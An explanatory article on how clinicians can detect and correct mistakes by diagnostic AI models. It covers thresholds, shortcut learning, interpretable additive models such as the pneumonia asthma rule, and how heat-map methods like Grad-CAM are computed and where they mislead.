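# Explaining clinical AI: what a clinician needs to see to correct a model's mistake

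## Diagnostic models, their mistakes and what it means to correct one

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes data about a patient, most often an image, and returns a score for a disease or an abnormal finding. Hospitals use these models on chest radiographs, mammograms and retinal photographs, and a clinician usually makes the final decision. Clinicians are supposed to catch the model's mistakes. How well they can do this depends on the kind of mistake and on how much they can find out about how the model produced its output. For this reason, many tools come with an explanation, commonly a colour overlay marking the parts of the image that contributed most to the score.

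### From film to score

The convolutional neural network has been a dominant design for image analysis since 2012. It receives a radiograph as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, typically from 0 to 255. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), a primer for radiologists, describes the basic operation. The network places a small grid of weights, called a kernel and often three pixels by three, over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. It then slides the kernel along and repeats the calculation across the whole image. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, whose values are high wherever the local pattern resembles the kernel. Different kernels detect different patterns, such as horizontal or vertical edges. The network sets negative values to zero, shrinks the maps (for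 instance by keeping only the largest value in each small patch) and runs further kernels over the result, so that later maps respond to patterns much larger and more complicated than an edge.

The last steps are easier to follow in a particular network. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a standard one, DenseNet-121, to score 14 chest findings on films reduced to 320 by 320 pixels. Its final layer of kernels produces 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells each. The network averages each map, which leaves 1,024 numbers to represent the film. For each finding it multiplies those numbers by 1,024 weights belonging to that finding and adds a constant. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

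$$z = b + \sum_{k=1}^{1024} w_k \bar{A}_k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\bar{A}_k$ is the average of map $k$, $w_k$ is its weight for the finding, $b$ is the constant and $p$ is the score. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

Software sets the kernels and weights during training. It runs the network on labelled films, measures how far the scores fall from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that narrows the gap. It repeats this many thousands of times. The adjustments depend only on how well the scores match the labels, so if some object on the film tends to accompany the disease, weights that respond to the object narrow the gap just as well as weights that respond to the disease.

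The score is also not automatically a probability. Because most findings are rare, Chapagai and colleagues counted each positive film up to eight times as heavily as a negative one during training. This weighting raises the scores, so a score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean that six in ten patients with that score have the finding.

### From score to finding

The tool flags a finding if the score exceeds a threshold and reports nothing otherwise. The distance between the score and the threshold is the confidence margin. With a threshold of 0.2, a film scoring 0.22 and a film scoring 0.95 get the same flag, though their margins are 0.02 and 0.75.

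Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. This choice can affect results more than the choice of product does. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, found that after adopting AI, some breast-screening programmes recalled fewer women for further tests and others recalled more. It attributes the difference to where each programme set the threshold and how it settled disagreements between readers, rather than to the algorithm.

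The usual measures of accuracy all come from four counts. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a commercial tool at the University of Tokyo Hospital. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. The team checked the tool's output on X-rays of patients lying on their backs against CT scans, counting each side of the chest separately.

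| | Pneumothorax on CT | No pneumothorax on CT |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged it | 76 | 19 |
| Tool did not flag it | 38 | 321 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags, here 76 of 114, or 67%. Nakamura and colleagues report a sensitivity of 61% after adjusting for patients who contributed several films. The 38 unflagged cases are misses, or false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 76 of 95, or 80%. The other 19 flags, on healthy sides, are false positives.

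Precision is the figure that matters most to a clinician looking at a flag, but it is also the least likely to hold in a new setting, because it depends on how common the disease is. A quarter of the sides in the Tokyo sample had a pneumothorax. If only 2 in 100 had one, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, would be right in about one flag out of five. Low precision is common in practice. When Chapagai and colleagues ran their network on 3,000 films from two hospitals in Hanoi, it raised 1,160 flags across 12 findings, and 656 of them were wrong.

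### Three kinds of mistake

Some mistakes are isolated, in that something about one patient's image misleads the model. Of the 19 false alarms in Tokyo, ten were skin folds, whose edge can resemble the edge of a collapsed lung. Four were air-filled spaces from emphysema, and two were devices lying on or outside the patient. The clinician sees that the model has flagged one thing as another, and a radiologist who knows skin folds can dismiss the flag from that film alone. Ten skin folds out of 19 is also a pattern that a developer might want to know about, but the radiologist does not need it to diagnose the patient correctly.

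A different sort of mistake comes from shortcuts, which are signals that predict the label in the training data but are not the disease itself. The best-documented shortcut in chest imaging is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let out the air of a pneumothorax. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a large public collection of chest films. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen film without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had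 drains, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. The network did badly on untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal.

A clinician would see very little of this shortcut on any one film, because an untreated pneumothorax that the tool fails to flag looks like any other miss. The reliance on drains came to light only because a radiologist reviewed the network's errors together and noticed how many of the missed cases had no drain. The shortcut also raises scores in patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found higher scores on films with drains in two datasets, in both men and women, whether or not they had a pneumothorax. Models for COVID-19 on chest radiographs also relied on shortcuts, and newer architectures have not eliminated the problem. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration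 as shortcut mitigation*, found the drain effect in a classifier built on a medical foundation model, a large network that others had already trained on different images.

The remaining kind of mistake occurs when a model still ranks sick patients mostly above healthy ones, but its threshold is wrong for a new hospital, machine or year. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 screening sites in London, with a threshold chosen from older data. At the two services, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier retrospective data.

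If a model flagged too many cases, a clinician would notice a worklist full of flags, most of them unconvincing. It is much harder to notice when a model flags too few. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied a single threshold to a commercial tool's scores across a Swiss screening programme. The tool flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines but 5.0% of those from Philips machines, where it did not flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found. Nothing on the screen would mark those 12 as different from the thousands of normal films around them. In *ORDER-DR* (2026), a study of a model for diabetic eye disease, a threshold that caught 94% of the patients needing referral in one dataset caught 43% in another. Chapagai and colleagues saw similar losses for some chest findings.

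### Overriding an output and repairing a model

"Correcting" a model can mean two different things. One is overriding it, where the clinician declines to follow the output for the patient at hand. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer may "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, according to the clause as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

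To override a model well, a clinician has to know something about the patient that outweighs the output, such as what the film shows to a trained eye, what last year's film showed, or what the CT found. Knowing why the model went wrong helps but is not required. A radiologist who recognises that a flagged finding is a skin fold can ignore the flag without understanding the network. Missed findings are harder to correct than false flags, which at least show the clinician where to check. When the model misses a finding, the clinician must find the disease unaided, and may not look if they have come to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance.

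An override also does not change the model, so the next patient with the same skin fold or the same untreated pneumothorax will get the same output. Repair means changing the model, its threshold or its training data so the mistake stops recurring. The treating clinician can rarely do this alone, but their report may prompt it.

The information needed to correct a model depends on the fault. For a misplaced threshold, counts from local patients may be enough. Kelly and colleagues looked at recall rates after about two weeks, moved the threshold, and brought the system's recall rate down to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. They did not need to know what the network responds to in a mammogram. But a new threshold does not fix every fault. When Blum and colleagues gave each machine its own best threshold, the tool still left 8 of the 33 cancers imaged on Philips machines unflagged,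 and they suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the tool.

Correcting a shortcut takes more, because somebody has to work out what the signal is and which patients carry it. Kina and Petersen show how a shortcut can be corrected once this is known. They trained a network on films in which drains and pneumothorax mostly occurred together, then tested it on films where one appeared without the other. It scored an AUC of 0.23, meaning that it usually ranked a healthy patient as more likely to have pneumothorax than a patient who had it. They then adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as though the disease were equally common in both groups, and the AUC rose to 0.73. On films where drain and disease coincided, it fell from 0.995 to the same 0.73, presumably because the network had been relying heavily on the drain. The test set held only 100 films, so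 the exact values should be treated with some caution. The method works only if the system is told whether each new patient has a drain, and nobody would think to supply that without already knowing that drains were the problem. Of the three kinds of mistake, shortcuts are the kind where an account of what the model used helps most.

### Transparency, explanations and interpretable models

Three terms for openness about a model are easy to confuse. Transparency concerns what people disclose about a system. The FDA's *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 announcement of principles that the US regulator wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, describes it as giving everyone who deals with a device the information that could affect risks and patient outcomes. This would include the training data, the threshold and the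 hospitals where the device was tested. Such information is not always available. Blum and colleagues learned from an executive at the manufacturer that the mammography tool had about 6 million training images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had not published a detailed account of them, which would have been useful to a hospital with Philips machines.

Even if a developer published every weight in a convolutional network, a radiologist would have several million numbers and no better idea why the model flagged a particular film. Post-hoc explanations are meant to fill that gap. A separate method produces them after the model has given its output, without changing the model. The familiar example in imaging is the heat map, a colour overlay showing how much each region contributed to the score. Many methods produce such explanations, but few studies test them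 on their intended readers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) screened 5,687 records and found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated the explanations.

A person can read an interpretable model's steps from input to output without a second method to explain them. A bedside score that adds points for age, breathing rate and blood pressure is an example. If the total is wrong because somebody entered the wrong age, the clinician can see the mistake and redo the sum.

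A post-hoc explanation can be wrong, and so can the model output it explains. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes between faithful and plausible explanations in language software, and the distinction applies equally to images. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces the person reading it. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

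An explanation can convince a clinician and still be wrong about what the model used. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a network estimated a child's stage of bone development from a radiograph of the hand. The team blurred the background on the training films of one age group, so that the network could identify that group from the blur and ignore the bones. They confirmed that it did by adding the blur to films from other groups and checking that more than 85% of them moved into the wrong class. They then applied four methods of producing heat maps, and none reliably revealed the blur. If one of those maps highlighted the small bones of the wrist, a radiologist would find it convincing, because a radiologist would look there too, but it would be a false account of this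 network.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation may well be worse than none. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation can lead users to believe that a model follows a rationale it doesn't. A clinician who is unsure about a model's flag then has one less reason to override it.

A faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong diagnosis. In Tokyo, the tool's heat map on one false alarm lay over the skin fold. If the map was faithful, it accurately explained a wrong answer and was useful because it showed the radiologist what to discount. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking clinicians what they find convincing, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that they cannot observe faithfulness directly. They have to infer it from indirect tests, which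 rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

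## Why seeing the signals a model used allows correction

A clinician who sees only a score can accept it or reject it. Suppose a tool gives a film a score of 0.6 for pneumothorax and the radiologist sees no collapsed lung. The radiologist can read the film again, but the score contains nothing to examine, leaving only the radiologist's and the tool's track records to compare. If the radiologist also knows that the score came mostly from a thin line near the ribs, they can look at that line again and decide whether it is the edge of the lung or a fold of skin.

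To correct a model this way, a clinician needs to know a signal the model actually used and be able to check it without relying on the model. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of hand radiographs, the heat maps did not reliably reveal the blur that the model used, so a reader would have had no signal to check.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. They think the explanation's faithfulness matters much less when the person faces a single isolated decision.

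A maze shows how an explanation can help a person check a program's answer. If the program says only whether a path runs from the entrance to the exit, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This is usually faster than finding a path, which may mean trying every corridor. The person can then accept the correct answers and work out only the rest, so the two together can do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This can work even with a poor model. If a program is right 10% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and the explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

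This check fails if the question changes slightly. If the program has to name the nearest of three exits, a drawn path to one of them does not help people judge the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Even in the original maze, the check works in only one direction, because a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that no other path exists.

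Unlike the drawn path, most explanations in medicine, such as heat maps and ranked lists of variables, describe how the model reached its answer but usually don't show whether the answer is right. A clinician may be reassured about a wrong answer because the model's reason is credible, or may reject a correct answer after noticing that the reason is bad. Fok and Weld allow that some explanations expose an obvious fault, such as when a lung-cancer model highlights an artefact outside the lung. The heat map over the skin fold in Tokyo is arguably another example.

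Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the person and model together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. In 21, neither was true. In the other three, the pair did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence. The pattern may be so neat because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the outcomes had been published. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other question answering. The one clinical entry, on sepsis treatment, is among the 21. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. If a model that scores 90% helped a doctor improve from 70% to 80%, the result would count as a failure.

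Later experiments mostly support the claim, though all of them used written answers rather than images. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and cited sources separately. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources were associated with less over-reliance. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared passages retrieved from a document with explanations written by a language model. Both made checking faster with no loss of accuracy, but the explanations raised reliance on the AI and the passages lowered it. In the fact-checking experiment of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 208 participants overwhelmingly found the underlying evidence more useful than the explanations,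 whether or not the AI was right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and found that improving the justifications required outside information suited to the subject. For a radiologist, that information might be last year's film or a CT scan.

Fok and Weld restrict their claim to decisions about individual cases. They exclude debugging and auditing, where they accept that a faithful account of the model may well be useful. The best-known correction of a clinical model was a case of debugging.

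### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at several institutions that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the variables. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced written rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

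The rule was true of the data. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, states that asthmatics have less risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their risk low.

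The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients or dropping the asthma variable, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed repair. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

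Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem. The asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so the rule would have made the predictions look better. Recognizing that the rule was dangerous for this purpose required knowing how hospitals treat asthma. But Caruana (2022), in the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know what happens to patients under existing care.

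### What an additive model shows

Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They trained a generalized additive model, which replaces each fixed weight in logistic regression with a curve. Risk can then rise slowly with age up to 65, say, and steeply afterwards. The version they used also has terms for some pairs of variables:

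$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the risk of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $f_j$ is the curve for variable $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is the term for a pair of variables. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. The sigmoid converts the log-odds to a risk, just as it converts an image network's total to a score. Because the model only adds these terms together, a doctor can read each one as a graph and remove it without changing the others.

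The pneumonia model had 56 such terms and an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The asthma graph again showed a reduced risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a reduced risk, and the 1990s project had not recognised either as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care explained these results too.

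To see what removing a term can do, suppose a patient's terms add up to log-odds of −2.0, including −0.7 from asthma, and the hospital admits anyone whose risk of death is above 15%.

| Illustrative patient | Log-odds | Risk of death | Decision at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the asthma term | −2.0 | 12% | Treat at home |
| Asthma term removed | −1.3 | 21% | Admit |

The doctor who makes this change does not have to distrust how the model uses age or blood pressure, which contribute the same amount as before.

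The −0.7 is larger than the real effect. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimate from 1989 pneumonia records that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by about 20%, a term of about −0.22. Removing a term of that size would raise the invented patient's risk only from 12% to 14%, and the hospital would still send the patient home. Removing the term may also correct too little, because it treats asthma as neutral, whereas Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics face a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. A doctor could make the term positive, but the records are a poor guide to how large it should be, since most of the asthmatics in them had intensive care.

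The asthma effect is one of many. In the same records, Lengerich and colleagues found that a history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30% and chronic lung disease by 18%. In intensive-care data from a different hospital, patients with a dangerously high blood sodium, above 155 milliequivalents per litre, were less likely to die than patients at 145. Doctors gave more fluids and electrolytes at the higher levels. The effects of past illnesses appeared in every type of model the team used, so a hospital cannot avoid them by choosing another algorithm.

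### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original. An explanation of a model that people still need must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its user cannot tell which cases those are.

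Rudin's point about outside information is more directly relevant to overriding a model. Clinicians often know things that are not in the database. If a score is readable, they can check whether it already includes a given fact and adjust for the fact if it doesn't. Otherwise, they risk counting the fact twice or leaving it out.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables, though many people accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. In data from a Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. Rudin argues that similar results can be expected elsewhere because many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and a large enough set of good models probably includes a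 readable one. This makes an accurate interpretable model likely in general but does not guarantee one for any particular task.

Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stronger proposal as a requirement that the deployer prove no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

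### Images, overlapping variables and missed errors

Rudin's case is weakest for images. The pneumonia model worked because its 46 variables already meant something to a doctor. A film of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 variables, and a curve for any one pixel's brightness would be useless, since the same pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on lung in the next. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that the usual approach of keeping only a few variables makes no sense for pixels. Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of an image with stored examples, reported to be about as accurate as the ordinary networks it came from. The worked example is a photograph of a sparrow, which is quite different from a chest radiograph. Concept models, which predict named findings first, are another attempt to give image models readable parts.

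For tabular data the evidence favours Rudin, although *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* describes explainable boosting machines, a widely used form of additive model, as sacrificing accuracy for explainability. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) compared an additive model with gradient boosting, an opaque method that adds up many small decision trees. On 15,589 intensive-care stays in Münster, the additive model had an AUC of 0.680 and gradient boosting had 0.665. On an American database, the additive model had 0.760 and gradient boosting had 0.772. These gaps are small, and neither method was clearly better.

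Overlapping variables are a harder problem for anyone editing a model. Suppose, as an extreme invented case, that every asthmatic in the data has an inhaler and nobody else does. A model could give asthma a weight of −0.7 and the inhaler 0, or asthma 0 and the inhaler −0.7, or asthma −1.7 and the inhaler +1.0. For each patient, all three models make the same prediction. Deleting the asthma term fixes the first model, doesn't change the second, and leaves the third adding an unintended 1.0 to every asthmatic's score.

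Real variables overlap less completely, but Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs would change if a correlated variable were added or removed and the model retrained. Pair terms make this problem worse, because, as *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) explains, a variable's effect can be divided between its own curve and its pair terms in different ways that all give the same predictions, unless an extra step called purification is used. Before deleting a suspicious term, a clinician should also look at the terms for related variables.

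The evidence hardest to reconcile with Rudin's position comes from experiments on whether people catch a readable model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 lay people to price New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not.

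In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they added a message to some screens pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the weights did harm again on screens without the message, but essentially none on screens with it. Doctors reading a clinical score may behave differently from lay people pricing apartments, but the result undercuts the assumption that people who can read a model will notice when it is wrong.

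Readable weights did help the researchers themselves. They found the apartments that the model would misprice by reading its weights and seeing how much a bathroom added to its price estimate. People found the asthma rule in much the same way, by inspecting a model before anyone used it on patients. Both examples suggest that readable models are more useful for finding faults in advance than for catching them one case at a time.

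### Clinicians as editors

The later paper *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presented GAM Changer, a program that lets clinicians make such corrections. It displays each curve of an additive model, and the user can flatten, smooth or delete parts of the curve while watching the effect on accuracy. A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, which delayed treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip so that a temperature in that range would not prevent an alert for a child who needed treatment.

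Some edits reflected preferences more than facts. Very low blood pressure readings were rare in the data and many were probably measurement errors, but the physician raised the model's predicted risk for them anyway, preferring false alarms to missed sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they might edit a prostate cancer model the other way, because they consider false positives the greater danger there.

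The team also edited the original pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero, which they called conservative, and removed an implausible fall in risk after age 100. The age edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the validation sample, and the edited model wrongly predicted death for two who had survived. The program showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether the edit was right, because the underlying records include the effects of treatment. There is also no check on an editor who is mistaken. One data scientist who tried the program worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

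In a study by Hegselmann and colleagues, two senior physicians and the model's developer examined all 85 of a model's graphs in four hours, found problems in 33 and removed 18. Their most useful discovery came from the histograms beside the graphs, which showed that the hospital had changed its procedure for measuring a blood-clotting test in 2019, making five of the graphs invalid for future patients. The reviewers also removed all five pair terms because they could not interpret them clinically. The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680, but dropping the pair terms accounts for the gain, since a version with only the 80 single-variable graphs had already scored 0.681.

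The physicians found the work difficult in ways a better display might not fix. They were used to weighing many measurements over a patient's whole stay, and struggled to judge one variable in isolation. They tended to make up explanations for odd curves without clear evidence, and the less they understood a graph, the more they trusted the algorithm to have found something real. Most graphs had some problem, so they removed only those where the fault was clear and affected many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues consider that rule vague and expect reviewers would often disagree about which graphs to remove.

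## How heat maps and feature scores are computed

Unlike an additive model, an image network outputs only a total score, so an attribution method has to divide the credit for that score among the pixels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that this problem has no unique solution. The total is known but each pixel's share is not, so infinitely many divisions add up correctly. Each method uses its own definition of credit to select one. Two methods can therefore produce different maps of the same film without either being incorrect.

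### Input gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use the derivative of the class total with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the total changes as that pixel gets brighter. For films very close to the patient's film $I_0$, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the derivatives as weights:

$$z(I) \approx z(I_0) + \sum_i g_i\,(I_i - I_{0,i}), \qquad g_i = \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial I_i}\right|_{I_0}$$

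The heat map shows the size of each $g_i$ without its sign. The bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the total most. Software can compute all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network, which takes a fraction of a second.

The derivative measures the model's sensitivity to a pixel, which is different from the pixel's contribution to the prediction. In the pneumonia model, the weight on asthma is the same for every patient, but it lowers the predicted risk only for patients who have asthma. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, which comes closer to measuring contribution.

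Both versions fail where the network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as a variable $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although it is the only reason the score is not 0. Maps of input gradients also tend to look noisy and differ little between classes.

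### Class activation mapping

Later methods work with the network's last feature maps instead of its pixels. The DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained averages its final maps before it weights and adds them. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that one can do the same sums in a different order. If the software multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together before averaging, it gets a grid with one value per cell:

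$$M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$$

Here $A_k(u,v)$ is the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(u,v)$, and $w_k$ is that map's weight for the finding. This grid is the class activation map. A cell's value is high where patterns that count towards the finding are strong, and negative where patterns that count against it are stronger.

### Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping needs a network that ends in an average followed by a single layer of weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended it to other convolutional networks by using derivatives in place of the weights. Grad-CAM has since become widespread in medical imaging. It takes five steps:

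1. The software runs the film through the network and stores the last feature maps.
2. It picks a finding and computes the derivative of that finding's total with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. It averages the derivatives over the $N$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps and sets negative values to zero.
5. It usually rescales the result so that the highest value is 1, enlarges it to the size of the film and colours it.

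Steps 3 and 4 in symbols are:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

In a network that ends in an average, every cell of map $k$ has the same derivative, $w_k/N$, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map divided by $N$, with the negative values removed. Dividing by $N$ doesn't change the picture because the map is then rescaled.

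A network with only two feature maps of four cells each is small enough to work by hand. The constant $b$ is zero here.

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_1=0.5,\qquad w_2=-1$$

The first map contributes $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ in the top-left cell, and the second contributes $-1 \times 2 = -2$ in the bottom-right:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\ \xrightarrow{\text{remove negatives}}\ \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \xrightarrow{\text{rescale}}\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

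The four cells of $M$ average 0, so the evidence for the finding and the evidence against it cancel exactly. Because Grad-CAM deletes the evidence against it, the reader still sees a bright spot in the top-left corner.

Rescaling also hides how strong the evidence is. The table shows the same calculation with different values in the top-left cell of $A_1$ and everything else unchanged.

| Top-left value of $A_1$ | Total | Score | Brightest cell after rescaling |
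|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.375 | 0.41 | Top-left, at 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | Top-left, at 1 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 0.99 | Top-left, at 1 |

All three heat maps are identical. A radiologist who takes a vivid red patch as a sign of strong evidence is mistaken, because the map does not show how strong the evidence is. The software can also draw an equally vivid map for a finding that the tool did not flag.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because, in the photographs they mainly worked with, something that counts against "cat" is likely to be another object, such as a dog. When they kept the negative values, the share of photographs in which the map put the object in the wrong place rose from 60% to 75%. Removing them helps locate an object, but a clinician deciding whether to override a score may also want to know what counted against the finding, and on a chest film this need not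 be a different object. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the derivatives, which would highlight the bottom-right cell in the worked example. Showing both maps would at least reveal that there was evidence on both sides, though if the software rescaled them separately, the reader still could not tell which side was stronger.

### The map is the score, spread over the film

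For a network that ends in an average, the relation between the map and the score is exact. Averaging the class activation map over its $N$ cells gives back the total that the network had already computed:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k \bar{A}_k = z - b$$

The heat map uses the same feature maps and weights as the score, so it can show which regions raised the score but cannot confirm that the score is correct. If the network has mistaken a skin fold for the edge of a lung, the high values around the fold raise the score and also make the map bright there.

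Chapagai and colleagues describe the heat map as a rearrangement of the evidence, not "an independent measurement of the decision". They also compared the class activation map with a Grad-CAM computed from derivatives on eight films, to check that the two are equivalent. The maps peaked at about 31 and differed by less than 0.00002.

Two films can have the same total score with the evidence in different places, so a heat map gives location information that the score does not contain. For example, a bright patch outside the chest would show a radiologist that some of the evidence came from there. Experiments are needed to determine whether location separates right answers from wrong ones in practice.

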